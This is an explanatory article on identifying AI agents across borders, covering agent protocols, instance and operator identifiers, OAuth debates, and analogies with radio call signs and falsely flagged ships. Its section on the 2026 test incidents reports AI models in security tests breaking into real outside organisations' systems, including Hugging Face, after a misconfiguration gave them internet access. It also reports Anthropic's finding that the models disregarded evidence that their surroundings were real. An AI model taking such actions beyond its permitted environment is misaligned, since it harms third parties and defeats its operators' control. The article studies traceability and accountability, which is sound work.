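# International identification of AI agents and their interaction protocols

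## AI agents, their protocols and the problem of tracing them

An AI agent is software driven by an AI model that plans and takes actions on someone's behalf, often through tools or other agents. Agents book travel, write and run code, answer customers and place orders, and much of this happens on other people's websites and services. International identification of AI agents is the effort to give agents identifiers that work across borders, so that people and companies affected by an agent's actions can find out whose agent it was and hold someone responsible. As of December 2026, no worldwide scheme did this. China has issued national standards on how agents identify themselves and interact, according to The Next Web's *UN’s digital agency launches an initiative to make AI agents trustworthy* (2026), while companies have mostly improvised their own arrangements.

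### Models, agents, instances and the people behind them

An AI agent is built around a model, usually a large language model, which takes in text and returns text. The model changes nothing in the world on its own. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, counts a system as an agent only if it runs a loop in which the model plans a step, other software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new input.

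Independence comes in degrees, so any line between agents and other software is partly a convention. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which documents 30 widely used products, used practical criteria for inclusion. A product had to make consequential decisions without continuous user input, pursue a broadly stated goal through at least three tool calls of its own, change its environment rather than only converse, and handle vague instructions across a range of tasks. Software that opens a hotel's website, compares dates and pays for a room can meet these criteria, while a chatbot that only recommends the hotel does not.

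One model may drive many agents. Nearly all the products in the index rely on three model families (GPT, Claude and Gemini), so knowing which model an agent uses reveals very little about who sent it. An instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and memory. An operator can start hundreds of instances from a single design, and each may disappear when its task ends. Flanagan (2026) points out in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that internet engineers have not always distinguished the software from a running instance of it. This confusion matters more when an agent can create other agents to do part of its work.

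An agent's operator is the person or organisation that runs it and can stop it. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Someone who runs an agent on a laptop to sort out their own holiday is both. When a company hires an agent service, the company is the principal and the supplier is the operator. The developer that trained the model may be another company that knows nothing about the task. In real products, these roles can be hard to separate. Staufer and colleagues describe the business agents that customers build on HubSpot's platform as a joint product, because HubSpot cannot anticipate every use and the customer cannot inspect how the underlying model behaves. A scheme that requires one responsible operator per agent would need a rule for such cases.

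### What the protocols do

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting an AI application to outside data and tools. Before MCP, according to Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*, every new data source needed its own custom connection. The application the user works with, called the host, opens a separate client for each outside service, and the service runs a server that lists what it offers. A hotel could run an MCP server with a tool for reserving rooms, which takes dates and a number of rooms and returns a confirmation. Under the design in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host keeps the full conversation and passes each server only the context it needs. Of the 30 products in the index, 20 supported MCP at the end of 2025.

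Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between agents. Google launched it in April 2025, and the first stable version followed in March 2026. More than 150 organisations back it, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026). Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, summarises the protocol as four objects. An Agent Card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in. A task is the unit of work, with its own number and a state such as working, completed or failed. Messages pass back and forth about the task, and an artifact is whatever the task produces. The agent that hands over the work never sees the other agent's model, tools or plan. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, give the example of a restaurant's agent that uses MCP to read the restaurant's stock system and A2A to ask a supplier's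 agent for an ingredient. The supplier's agent may propose a substitute.

Two older standards bodies have also taken up the subject. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for digital technology, has worked on telephone networks and radio spectrum for decades. The Next Web reports that the ITU has a new focus group on agents, and notes that the agency sets standards but does not enforce them. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) is an open body of engineers that writes many of the internet's technical standards. Flanagan reports that identifying AI agents was a recurring theme at its meeting in San Francisco in late 2026.

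### A booking that crosses four countries

Delegation here means passing some of one's authority to an agent, or from one agent to another. Suppose a firm in Brazil needs 4 hotel rooms in Japan. It gives the task to a Canadian operator's agent, which delegates the booking to a Singaporean operator's agent. The second agent then orders 40 rooms from a hotel in Japan.

The Brazilian firm is the principal. The hotel is the relying party, which must decide whether to accept an agent's request. The firm wanted 4 rooms, but the hotel reserved 40. The error could have occurred in at least three places: the firm may have mistyped the number, the Canadian operator's agent may have passed it on incorrectly, or the Singaporean operator's agent may have misread a correct message. The hotel is now holding 36 unwanted rooms and may have turned other guests away.

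Control weakens along this chain. Reid and colleagues observe that an organisation governs every link between agents inside it. Contracts or a platform's terms can govern a link between organisations. A link to an unknown agent on the open web may not be governed by anything. The firm has a contract with the Canadian operator, and the two operators may have one with each other, but the hotel has only the order.

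Chains like this were still unusual in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in several industries and found that they rarely connected agents to one another by design, and that the agents dealing with outsiders were mostly narrow and strictly limited. The Agentic AI Foundation, which hosts A2A and has an interest in its success, reports that the protocol is in production use in supply chains, finance and mobile phones. Both can be true, because use by large early adopters is weak evidence of what the typical firm does. The available protocols make the hotel's problem possible, but it is probably not an everyday event.

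From the order itself, the hotel can learn:

- the dates, the number of rooms, and whatever guest names, contact details and payment details the agent entered;
- the network address from which the order arrived, and the label that the software gave for itself;
- for a minority of products, which company's agent sent the request.

Unless somebody volunteers the information, the hotel cannot learn:

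- in many cases, whether a person or an agent placed the order;
- that the original instruction was for 4 rooms;
- that a Canadian operator's agent stood between the firm and the agent that ordered;
- which instance placed the order, and whether it is still running and placing others;
- whether anyone with the right to do so approved 40 rooms;
- who could stop the agent, and who is legally responsible for it.

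Of the 30 products in the index, 21 had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI. Seven published stable labels and network addresses that a website could check. Six used labels like those of the ordinary Chrome browser and addresses like those of homes or local machines, so their traffic resembled a person's. One, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents up to 31 December 2025 and did not test the products, so the counts describe what developers had disclosed by then and may understate what some agents do now. Amazon has already threatened legal action over Comet, a browser agent from the search company Perplexity, because it did not identify itself as an agent.

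The protocols alone would not close the gap. If the hotel took bookings through an MCP server, it would receive a request for 40 rooms, but the conversation that led to the request would stay with the host application. This protects the customer's privacy but also hides the mistake from the hotel. In A2A, the agent that takes on the work publishes an Agent Card, so the hotel's booking agent would show its card to the customer's agent but need not receive one in return.

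### Identifying, authenticating and authorising

An identifier is a string that refers to one thing within a stated system of names. Identifying an agent means establishing which name it goes by. Authenticating it means checking that the party using the name is its holder. Authorising it means deciding that it may do a particular thing, which for a delegated task depends on whether the principal gave it a mandate. The hotel could identify and authenticate the agent and still not know whether to accept the order.

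Authentication relies mainly on digital signatures. The signer keeps one of two mathematically related keys private and publishes the other. The signer's software combines the private key with a message to produce a signature, and anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches that exact message. Small numbers can illustrate RSA, one of several schemes in use. The Brazilian firm publishes the numbers 55 and 3 and keeps 27 secret. To sign the message "4", its software raises 4 to the 27th power, divides by 55 and keeps the remainder, 49, as the signature. The hotel raises 49 to the 3rd power, which gives 117,649, divides by 55 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the message. If somebody changes the message to "40" on the way, the signature still yields 4, so the hotel can tell that something is wrong. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, to keep others from working out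 the private key from the public one, and real systems sign a short fingerprint of the message instead of the message itself.

A valid signature shows only that someone with the private key signed this text. If the Singaporean operator's agent signs its own order for 40 rooms, the signature will pass every check and the order will still be wrong. The hotel could detect the error from the firm's signed "4", but only if that was passed down the chain to it. A signature also does not identify a legally responsible person or organisation. For that the hotel needs a binding, a verified link between an identifier and such a person or organisation. It may find one through a registry, a body or system that records identifiers and who holds them, or in a credential, a signed statement about the holder of an identifier that others can check. The signature on a request from ChatGPT Agent lets a website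 confirm that the request came from that product, but does not by itself show which customer asked for it.

Flanagan argues that knowing which software is making a request reveals little about whether to allow it, and that proof of authority need not identify the person who gave it. The ITU similarly treats identity alone as insufficient and asks under what conditions others should trust an agent to act. The hotel might not need the firm's name if it has proof that the agent may book up to 4 rooms, with payment guaranteed.

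Privacy is one reason to want it that way. People's instructions to agents contain more about their purposes than their web browsing does. In Flanagan's example, a traveller tells an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition, stays under a set price and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. If the agent used the same identifier with airlines, clinics and recruiters, those services could combine what each knows about the traveller. The Brazilian firm may also want discretion, if the 4 rooms are for people negotiating a takeover. Some uses of identification, such as offering agents a faster way to book, may not require knowing the principal. Settling who pays for 36 empty rooms does require that somebody can be found, but a party other than the hotel could hold the name at first.

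### The 2026 test incidents

An incident disclosed in July 2026 showed that tracing an agent can be difficult in practice. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found an intruder in its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. Staff could reconstruct the timeline from a log of more than 17,000 events, but the company said it did not know which model was responsible. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

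That announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search the records of its security tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organisations. The test instructions stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access. The earliest case was in April. Anthropic contacted the organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had not detected the activity. In September Anthropic published a longer assessment of the models' behaviour and added a fourth case, from January, which it had discovered only in August. By the time of the September assessment, it had notified everyone affected.

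If the traffic had carried an identifier linked to a registry, Hugging Face could have looked up the operator during its investigation. It could also have told the operator to stop the agent, which is often the more urgent part of notification. The benefit for the organisations in Anthropic's cases is less certain. Two of them had not noticed the intrusion, so an identifier would have helped them only once somebody read the logs, or if software had been checking arriving agents automatically.

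The agents would also have needed to carry the identifier. A rule that covered only agents meant to go online would have missed all four cases, because Anthropic and its testing partner both thought the test machines were cut off from the internet. Anthropic found no attempt by the models to hide evidence of what they did, which suggests that a label attached by the surrounding network equipment would have stayed in place. A person deliberately using an agent to break in would try to remove the label. These incidents provide little evidence about that situation, because the public knows the operators' names only from the operators' own announcements.

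Even in these cases, it matters whether an identifier names the instance or the operator. The four Anthropic cases comprised seven test runs, each with one instance, and four of the runs hit the same organisation. That organisation would have seen four separate visitors if the identifiers named instances, but only one if they named the operator.

No identifier would have prevented the acts. Anthropic concluded that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented them. It also faulted the models, which tended to disregard evidence that their surroundings were real and took harmful actions while focusing narrowly on the task. An operator that expects to be traced might check its test machines more carefully, but neither company's account contains evidence of this.

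### From tracing an agent to making someone answer

Traceability means being able to get from an action back to the agent and the people behind it. Accountability means being able to make a responsible person explain, stop or pay for what the agent did. Traceability does not guarantee accountability. In the Hugging Face case, it was public knowledge by 21 July whose models had entered the company's systems, but it was still unclear what would come of the company's report to the police. Similarly, the hotel might obtain the Singaporean operator's name and address, write to it, and never hear back.

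Accountability can also come without much tracing. If the hotel takes full payment in advance and refuses refunds, it gets its money without knowing which agent made the mistake, and the firm and the two operators are left to argue over who was responsible. For many ordinary purchases, deposits and spending limits will be cheaper than tracing. They do less for a company whose systems an agent has entered, since that agent never made a purchase.

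Reid and colleagues hold that each agent should have an identifiable responsible party who answers for it. One reason is that the usual deterrents do not work on the software, because nobody can dismiss or sue an instance that ceased to exist an hour after the booking. For the hotel to trace an order for 40 rooms to a person or organisation that answers for it, a scheme must complete the following steps.

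1. Choose what the identifiers name, whether models, agents, instances, operators or some combination.
2. Allocate the identifiers so that no two holders share one, and verify who each holder is.
3. Let the hotel check, when the order arrives, that the agent holds the identifier it presents and has authority for 40 rooms.
4. Keep provenance records, meaning evidence of which agent did what, when, and under whose authority, so that an investigator can find the hand-off at which 4 became 40.
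5. Get from the identifier to a responsible person or organisation in Brazil, Canada or Singapore whom the hotel, a regulator or a court can actually reach.
6. Secure compliance from operators that would prefer to stay anonymous, including those in countries with little interest in the scheme.
7. Settle which bodies write the standards and who may change them.

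## Deciding what an identifier should name

The hotel in the example could receive an identifier for any of six things. A model version is one release of a trained model. An agent product is software built around a model and offered under one name. A deployment is a product set up by a particular operator, with its own instructions, tools and permissions. The other three are the running instance, the operator and the principal.

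| Unit | Question it helps to answer | How long it lasts | How many there would be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which trained model chose the actions? | Months to years | Few, each shared by a great many agents |
| Agent product | Which software is this, and who publishes it? | Years | Thousands |
| Deployment | Which set-up, with which tools and permissions? | Weeks to years | Up to thousands for one popular product |
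| Running instance | Which copy did this? | Seconds to months | Millions a year for a large operator |
| Operator | Who can stop it? | As long as the person or company exists | One for each person or company that runs agents |
| Principal | Who wanted this done? | As long as the person or company exists | One for each person or company that uses agents |

Instances far outnumber the other things an identifier could name. In *Client instances are actors not new clients*, McGuinness considers 1,000 agents that each start five short-lived sub-agents a day, which adds up to about 1.8 million instances a year (1,000 × 5 × 365). Deployments are fewer than instances but can still outnumber applications. One application for the workplace chat service Slack can run under a single identifier in thousands of customers' workspaces, each with its own permissions.

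### Unique and partial identifiers

A model version cannot single out an agent, because many agents run on the same model. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, put this formally. They start from a domain, meaning the setting within which a name has meaning, such as one trading platform. Write v(a, x) for the value of attribute a for agent x. The attribute is an identifier in that domain if:

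- v(a, x) exists for every agent x in the domain;
- v(a, x) ≠ v(a, y) whenever x and y are different agents.

A partial identifier is an attribute that has the same value for at least two agents. One example is a model hash, a short string that software computes from a model's files, so that identical files give identical strings. If AgentX and AgentY come from the same release and both have the hash 0x9af4, the hash narrows a search to agents with that model but doesn't distinguish between the two.

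Whether an attribute identifies a single thing depends on the domain in which it is used. The number 412 identifies one room within a hotel, but it is only a partial identifier across Japan, where many hotels have a room 412. An international scheme would need to add something to each local name, such as the issuer's name.

Partial identifiers become more useful when combined. The model, the operator and the minute an order was placed might together leave only one candidate. This helps an investigator, but it can also help an outsider identify a customer whose name nobody has disclosed.

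Requiring identifiers to be unique does not determine what they should name, because the definition of uniqueness assumes agreement about which agents are different. A designer therefore cannot use it to decide whether a copy counts as a new agent. The definition also allows one operator to hold a thousand valid identifiers and pose as a thousand customers, a threat that Ramil and colleagues include in their analysis.

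### Copies, updates and sub-agents

An aircraft's tail number stays with one physical object. The operator of an AI agent can copy the agent, update it, replace its model or have it start other agents within seconds. Whether the identifier changes in each case depends on what it names.

| Unit | Copy | Software update | New model | Sub-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Same | Same | New | Same if it uses the same model |
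| Agent product | Same | Same, unless each version has its own | Usually same | Same if it is the same product |
| Deployment | Same, unless someone sets the copy up separately | Same | Usually same | Usually same within one operator's systems |
| Running instance | New | Same if the instance keeps running | Proposals differ | New, ideally with a link to the parent |
| Operator | Same, unless someone else runs the copy | Same | Same | New if another operator runs it |
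| Principal | Same, unless the copy works for someone else | Same | Same | Same, though the link is easily lost |

Operators and principals keep their identifiers through most of these changes, so the identifiers suit a claim that the hotel brings months later. However, they do not show which copy went wrong. Instance identifiers can, but they require detailed rules about when an instance begins and ends.

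### The 2024 proposal for instance identifiers

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines an instance by its initial user and its history of interaction, which is roughly one chat session. The ID it proposes consists of an identifier for the instance and a set of attributes. The identifier combines a system part, shared by all instances of a system, with an instance part.

Attributes can be any information that might help someone who deals with the agent. They may cover its behaviour (such as earlier incidents), its properties (such as test results), its context (such as its instructions and memory) and its relationships to other agents. For a first version, Chan and colleagues suggest a link to the system's published documentation, a database of incidents involving that system, and the IDs of the instance's ancestors and descendants. Different parties could see different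 attributes, so a regulator might see the user's identity while a website would not.

They propose the following rules for change:

- A saved session keeps its ID when the user reloads it, because its earlier incidents still bear on how it behaves.
- If a user asks for a second answer and continues from both, the two branches have separate IDs that link to their common ancestor.
- If software merges two instances, the result has a new ID linked to both, since the originals may continue to run.
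- A system that has had further training has a new system identifier, linked to the old one.

These rules work only if the company running the agents notices the change. It may not notice when a user pastes an old conversation into a new session, or combines the outputs of two instances in a program on their own computer. To detect pasted conversations, the company might have to compare users' inputs for similarities, which Chan and colleagues think may be appropriate only where the stakes are high.

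They illustrate the intended uses with three hypothetical cases. In one, a malfunctioning agent floods several services with faulty requests. Each service reports the same ID, and the company running the agent investigates and shuts it down. Any one service could have blocked the agent, but the agent could still have moved on to others. In another, an auditor checks an agent's history for malicious instructions inserted by an outsider and adds a certificate to the agent's ID. The check gives the auditor access to the whole history, which may be private.

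In the remaining case, which concerns scam calls, an agent starts sub-agents with several providers, and a telephone company records the ID behind each call. The police then follow the links back to the parent agent and its user. Chan and colleagues concede that the police might be able to trace the calls with network addresses, so the IDs may only save time. The scammer could also choose providers that issue no IDs, unless the telephone company refused to connect agents without one.

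Chan and colleagues favour limited experiments with IDs, chiefly for large financial transactions and for agents that contact people, rather than making IDs compulsory everywhere. Services could still admit agents without IDs but limit how fast they make requests. Under that approach, the hotel might ask for an ID with an order for 40 rooms but not with a request for its price list.

The proposal has several limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. A recipient must be able to check that the ID is unaltered, came from the claimed issuer and belongs to this instance, and must also trust the issuer. If those checks fail, an attacker could use someone else's ID and expose an innocent user to accusations. People who run agents on their own machines have no company to issue IDs for them and could be locked out of services. Attributes can also go out of date. As of April 2024, for example,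 OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the model's original documentation. A holder could lend an ID to somebody else, or use it to buy goods and then hand them over. Services might use IDs to rank customers unfairly, or agents with IDs might come to deal only with one another, leaving everyone else little choice but to get one.

Later proposals share parts of this design. Ramil and colleagues, for example, combine a unique identifier with a model hash, measurements of behaviour and a link to a responsible human. Products lag behind these proposals. At the end of 2025, even ChatGPT Agent's signed requests identified only the product. Much of the work on identifying instances now takes place in standards for online access.

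### The OAuth debate

OAuth is a standard that lets an application use someone's account at another service without their password, for instance to read their calendar. It has been around for nearly two decades (Flanagan, 2026, *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*), and MCP servers use it to control access. In OAuth, the application is called a client and has a client identifier.

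At the IETF's November 2026 meeting, the OAuth working group held a joint session with WIMSE, a group that works on identity for running software. According to Flanagan, they discussed the assumptions behind client identifiers, which can fail to distinguish a piece of software from one running copy of it. Flanagan gives the example of an agent that creates a sub-agent, and asks what a service dealing with the sub-agent needs to know.

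Under the standard's 2015 registration rules, quoted in RFC Editor's *RFC Errata*, no two clients should have the same identifier at the same time, but a server may give one identifier to several instances of a client. Engineers were already discussing how to link different instances of the same software in an OAuth mailing list thread, *Client Instances of An Application* (Justin, 2013).

A client identifier can be too narrow or too broad. With dynamic registration, an application registers separately with each server and receives a new identifier from each. *Solving the Missing Trust Anchor in Dynamic Client Registration with CIMD* (Parecki, 2026) describes servers that accumulate thousands of records with no way to determine which can be safely deleted. An attacker can also register the name and logo of a genuine application, and the server cannot distinguish between the two. Agent platforms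 have the opposite problem because they register once and run all their instances under that identifier, according to *OAuth 2.0 AI Agent Instance Profile* (McGuinness, 2026).

In an invented example from McGuinness's essay on client instances, an agent acting for an employee named Alice copies 80,000 customer records to an outside address. The log shows the product's name, Alice's name and a valid permission, but nobody can tell which of the supplier's thousands of instances copied the records. The supplier may have to disable the product for every customer. If the log also named the instance and its parent, the supplier could cut off that instance alone, though it might still act until its existing permission expired.

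Engineers are working on identifiers for both the software and its running instances. *OAuth Client ID Metadata Document* (Parecki and Smith, 2026), a working group draft, makes the client identifier a web address where the application publishes its details. This identifies the software, but it works less well for software without a stable address. McGuinness's profile, one engineer's proposal rather than an adopted standard, adds an identifier for each instance. It builds on *OAuth 2.0 Client Instance Assertion* (McGuinness, 2026), which defines a signed statement about a single instance.

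Under McGuinness's profile, an instance keeps its identifier for as long as it runs, even if its cryptographic keys or main model change. After a model change, though, it needs fresh signed evidence before it can obtain further access. Chan and colleagues would instead change the system part of the identifier when the model changes. Their rule suits a service that accepted the agent because of tests on the old model, while McGuinness's suits an investigator who wants to follow one agent through the change. A scheme could serve both by keeping the instance's identifier constant and recording the model as an attribute.

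When an instance starts a sub-agent that needs its own access, the parent's entry stays in the sub-agent's record, so an agent cannot escape identification by creating another. This guarantee covers only the steps that servers handle under the profile. If a chain crosses to another platform, the outcome depends on what the two sides have agreed. The hotel's order crossed from a Canadian operator to a Singaporean one, so the guarantee might not cover it. Trust is also a concern, because the platform that runs an instance will typically be the party that vouches for it.

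Even the word "instance" needs a common definition. Chan and colleagues use it to mean one user's history with a system. McGuinness's essay uses it for the running software, which may serve many customers at once, and excludes user sessions. The later profile accepts a session, a task or a piece of running software, so two operators could both follow it and still count the same activity differently.

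### When proof of authority is enough

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, agrees with Flanagan that knowing who is asking for access is not enough to decide whether to grant it. Some transactions don't require identity, such as when a shop accepts a banknote from a stranger.

*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by employees of companies including OpenAI, Amazon's cloud business and Okta, starts with identity instead. An early version, *AI-Auth* (IETF, 2026), requires every agent to have an identifier and credentials, and other parties authenticate the agent before they decide what it may do. The disagreement with Flanagan is smaller than it looks, because this identifier names running software, while Flanagan's main worry is about exposing the person behind it.

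How useful proof of authority is on its own depends on what the agent is doing. It is very useful for a purchase, since proof of a 4-room limit would let the hotel refuse an order for 40. But if the firm mistyped the limit and the proof allows 40 rooms, the hotel would accept a valid order and then need someone to deal with once the dispute begins. That could be a payment company that knows the firm.

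Reading a public web page requires even less identification. The website's operator has no permission to check, and for a page behind a paywall needs only proof that someone has paid. The operator may still want to know that the visitor is an agent because, as Flanagan observes, an agent that never sees advertisements threatens some business models. A simple label would be enough. If an agent makes too many requests, the operator needs to recognise it when it returns, but does not need to know whose it is.

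An agent's authority is a poor guide to harmful acts. An intruder has no authority or has stolen someone else's. In McGuinness's example, the agent that took the records had every permission it needed. The victim needs to know which instance to stop and who runs it. A service's last chance to require that information is when the agent requests permission.

### The hotel's order under three units

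Suppose the hotel receives three orders on the same night. The Singaporean operator's agent orders 40 rooms. Another instance run by the same operator orders 2 rooms for an unrelated customer. An agent run by a French company orders 1 room. All three agents use the same model version.

If identifiers name model versions, the three orders look alike. The hotel can look up the model's published test results and perhaps report a fault to its developer. But it cannot tell who sent the 40-room order, and blocking that identifier would turn away all three customers.

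If identifiers name operators, the hotel can see that two orders came from the Singaporean company and one from the French company. It knows whom to contact about the 40 rooms, provided that the identifier is bound to a real company. But it cannot tell the agent that placed that order from the one that booked 2 rooms, so if it blocks the operator, it also loses a good customer. The operator could probably work out which instance placed the order from the time it was made, if it kept records and chose to help.

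If identifiers name instances, the hotel can tell all three agents apart. It can refuse further orders from the one that requested 40 rooms and keep the other two bookings. But a bare instance identifier, such as a random number, does not show that two of the agents belong to the same company or where that company is. A link to the parent instance could reveal that a Canadian operator's agent was behind the order. The identifier alone would not show where 4 rooms became 40 under any of the three choices.

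### Choosing the unit

The choice of what an identifier names should start from what the relying party will do with the information. To stop one misbehaving agent, it needs to know which instance is responsible, and to recover money, it needs to know the operator or the principal. To rely on safety tests, it needs to know the model version and usually the deployment too, since different tools and permissions can make the same model more or less dangerous.

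The identifier also has to remain useful for as long as people need it. An instance may disappear within a minute, while a dispute over 36 empty rooms may take a year. An instance identifier helps in that dispute only if somebody recorded whose instance it was. The rules for changing identifiers should also prevent an operator from escaping a bad history by restarting an agent or having it start another.

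A layered identifier, which combines units such as an operator, a deployment and an instance, can work without an enormous central registry. McGuinness recommends that whoever vouches for instances create the identifiers within a set of names it already controls. If an international scheme did this, its registry could keep one entry per operator, and each operator would number its own instances. The operator would still have to issue signed evidence for each instance and keep records after the instance ended. More detailed identifiers also give outsiders more information to link together.

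Extra layers of identification are easiest to justify when an operator runs many instances, a single act could do serious damage, and somebody may need to stop one agent without stopping the rest. Large payments and access to another organisation's systems meet these conditions, while public web pages and small prepaid bookings generally do not. Extra layers would add little for a person who runs a single agent on a laptop. For the 40-room order, a reasonable minimum would be to name the operator and instance, and to withhold the Brazilian firm's name unless a dispute made it necessary.

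## Identifiers allocated by states, as with radio call signs

An international registry with one entry per operator would still need somebody to issue the identifiers and check who received them. One option is to divide the identifiers among states and let each state issue its share. Radio has worked this way since before the First World War. A call sign is the string of letters and digits that a radio station transmits to identify itself, and its first characters indicate the issuing state.

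### From a signal to a state

The current rules are in the ITU's *Identification of stations*, which is Article 19 of the Radio Regulations, the treaty that governs the use of radio. A call sign gets from the ITU to a listener in four steps:

1. The ITU allocates one or more series of call signs to each member state. A series is a block of combinations with the same opening characters.
2. The state licenses a station and assigns it a call sign from the series. For amateur stations, the ITU's rules also require the state to verify the operator's technical qualifications.
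3. The station transmits its call sign. National law usually spells out this duty. In the United States, for example, each station must follow the identification procedure for its class under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Station identification requirement* (1969).
4. A listener reads the state from the opening characters and contacts its radio authority, which can look up the licence holder.

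W1AW is the call sign of the American Radio Relay League's station in Connecticut. The W alone indicates the United States, because all combinations beginning with W are allocated to it. Only the W is set by international agreement. Under American rules, the 1 stands for New England and AW identifies the individual station. The digit is less reliable, since American amateurs may keep their call signs when they move to another region. For most states a listener needs two characters, and for a few, three. Eswatini has 3DA to 3DM and Fiji has 3DN to 3DZ, so "3D" could be either.

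States notify the ITU of the call signs they assign to ships and coast stations, and the ITU's Secretary-General has to ensure that no two stations have the same sign. States do not have to notify the ITU of the signs they assign to amateurs. For an American amateur call sign such as W1AW, only the American regulator has to keep a record of the holder.

Early call signs often indicated a company instead of a state. The *Titanic*'s call sign in 1912 was MGY, and the M marked it as a station of the Marconi company, which supplied the equipment and operators. A 1906 conference in Berlin had required distinct three-letter call signs but did not divide the combinations among countries. That division followed a 1912 conference in London. The United States received all the combinations beginning with N and W and most of those beginning with K.

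Amateurs stayed outside the system for longer. Hiram Percy Maxim, a founder of the League, had the call sign 1AW, with no country prefix. When amateur signals began to cross the Atlantic in the early 1920s, two people in different countries could have the same sign, so amateurs informally added a letter for the country. A conference in Washington in 1927 extended official prefixes to them, and Maxim's sign became W1AW the next year. Agent identifiers that each platform issues for its own purposes could be duplicated in the same way once agents from different platforms interact.

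### What Article 19 requires

Article 19 requires every transmission to be identifiable, by an identification signal or other means, and bans false or misleading identification. Stations in several services, including broadcasting, amateur and mobile radio, must transmit an identification signal as often as practicable and at least once an hour. If this would interrupt traffic unreasonably, they must identify themselves at the beginning and end of each transmission instead. Automatic distress signals from lifeboats are exempt. States may make their own rules for military stations, but these stations should, as far as possible, use call signs that show their nationality.

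Some of the more obscure provisions would suit agents well. A lifeboat's radio uses the parent ship's call sign followed by two digits, and sub-agents could be named the same way. When several stations work together as relays, each should, as far as practicable, transmit its own identification or those of all the stations concerned. Under an equivalent rule, the order for 40 rooms might have reached the hotel with the Canadian operator's identifier as well as the Singaporean operator's.

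A missing identifier can also be informative. When a navigation beacon malfunctions, its operator may remove the identification signal so that navigators know not to rely on the beacon. A service could be similarly cautious with an agent that has no identifier, but only if most legitimate agents had one.

Mobile phones do not announce a call sign. Article 19 instead allows automated mobile systems to identify users through a registration database, provided that the system can link the calling number to a particular user. The stated purposes are answering distress calls, avoiding interference and billing. This is probably a better model for agents than the traditional call sign, because an authorised investigator can trace a number to its user without every recipient learning who that is.

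Article 19 relies on states to enforce these rules. The ITU cannot fine the owner of a station that transmits somebody else's call sign, or switch the station off.

### Ship and aircraft numbers

Ships also have a number for automatic equipment, the maritime mobile service identity (MMSI). It has nine digits, and a ship's MMSI begins with three maritime identification digits that indicate the state. For instance, a number beginning with 431 belongs to a Japanese ship. The ITU limits how many of these three-digit codes a state may claim to its number of notified ships divided by 1,000, plus one. A state with 2,500 ships could therefore have at most three (2,500 ÷ 1,000 + 1 = 3.5). States must also try to reuse the numbers of ships that have left their registers.

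The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN agency for aviation, allocates blocks of 24-bit aircraft addresses to states. The state that registers an aircraft assigns it an address, which the aircraft's transponder transmits. The United States has 1,048,576 addresses, Japan has 262,144, and many small states have 1,024.

With 24 bits, the whole system has 16,777,216 addresses, which is ample for aircraft. If people started 1,000 new agents a second and each needed its own address, the addresses would run out in about 4.7 hours. The 1.8 million instances a year in McGuinness's example would use up the American block in about seven months.

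Longer numbers would easily solve this problem. At the same rate of 1,000 agents a second, 64-bit numbers would last about 585 million years, so there would be no need to reuse old identifiers.

Verifying the holders is much harder to scale up. If an official took one minute to verify each new agent, 60,000 officials would have to be working at all times. This is another reason to verify only operators and let them number their own instances.

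### False flags and false identities

A listener who identifies a state from a call sign's prefix has not verified that the state issued the call sign. Ships' flags have the same weakness, and a growing number of shipowners exploit it. A ship's flag identifies the state that registers the ship. *Registration of ships and fraudulent registration matters*, from the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, explains that the law of the sea requires this state to exercise jurisdiction and control over the ship. S&P Global's *Challenges of false-flagged vessels in maritime safety & compliance* (2025) defines a falsely flagged ship as one that displays or transmits the flag details of a state that has not registered it.

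The Democratic Republic of the Congo first raised the problem at the IMO in 2017, when it reported about 73 ships using its flag fraudulently. The IMO listed 470 falsely flagged ships worldwide at the end of 2025 and 580 by the summer of 2026, according to The Maritime Executive's *False Flag Ops Continue to Grow in Avoidance of Sanctions*. That is only about half a percent of the world's more than 100,000 merchant ships. Some of the increase may reflect better reporting.

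False flags are far more common among ships with a strong reason to hide. Windward, which sells analysis of ship movements, estimates that about 430 tankers trade with Iran and that 62% of them are falsely flagged. By its count, around 90% of the tankers that use fraudulent registries are under Western sanctions. Many falsely flagged ships have also escaped ordinary safety checks. *IMO Counts 529 Vessels Flying False Flags* (Joshua, 2026) reported that 356 of the 529 ships in the IMO's February 2026 count had no classification society, the type of body that inspects a ship's structure and machinery.

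The simplest technique is to transmit false data. A ship's tracking equipment sends its MMSI without a digital signature, so a crew can enter another number, such as that of a scrapped ship. Another is to get papers from a fake registry. Windward identified 22 fraudulent registries. Some claim to represent states that have no international registry, while others imitate a genuine one. Mondaq's *21 fake flag states 50 bogus websites one scam operation*, which summarises an investigation by the shipping newspaper Lloyd's List, describes around 50 fraudulent websites. Their creators often copied the layout, web addresses and QR codes of real registries.

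The supporting documents may be false too. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, describes a tool for generating fraudulent certificates and a connected group of sites that includes a ship registry, classification societies and training centres. An inspector who checked one document against another might be comparing two documents from the same fraud. The IMO began reviewing its own data on member states after fraudulent registries turned up there as governments' official contact points, according to Lloyd's List's *Fake flag investigation prompts IMO data review*.

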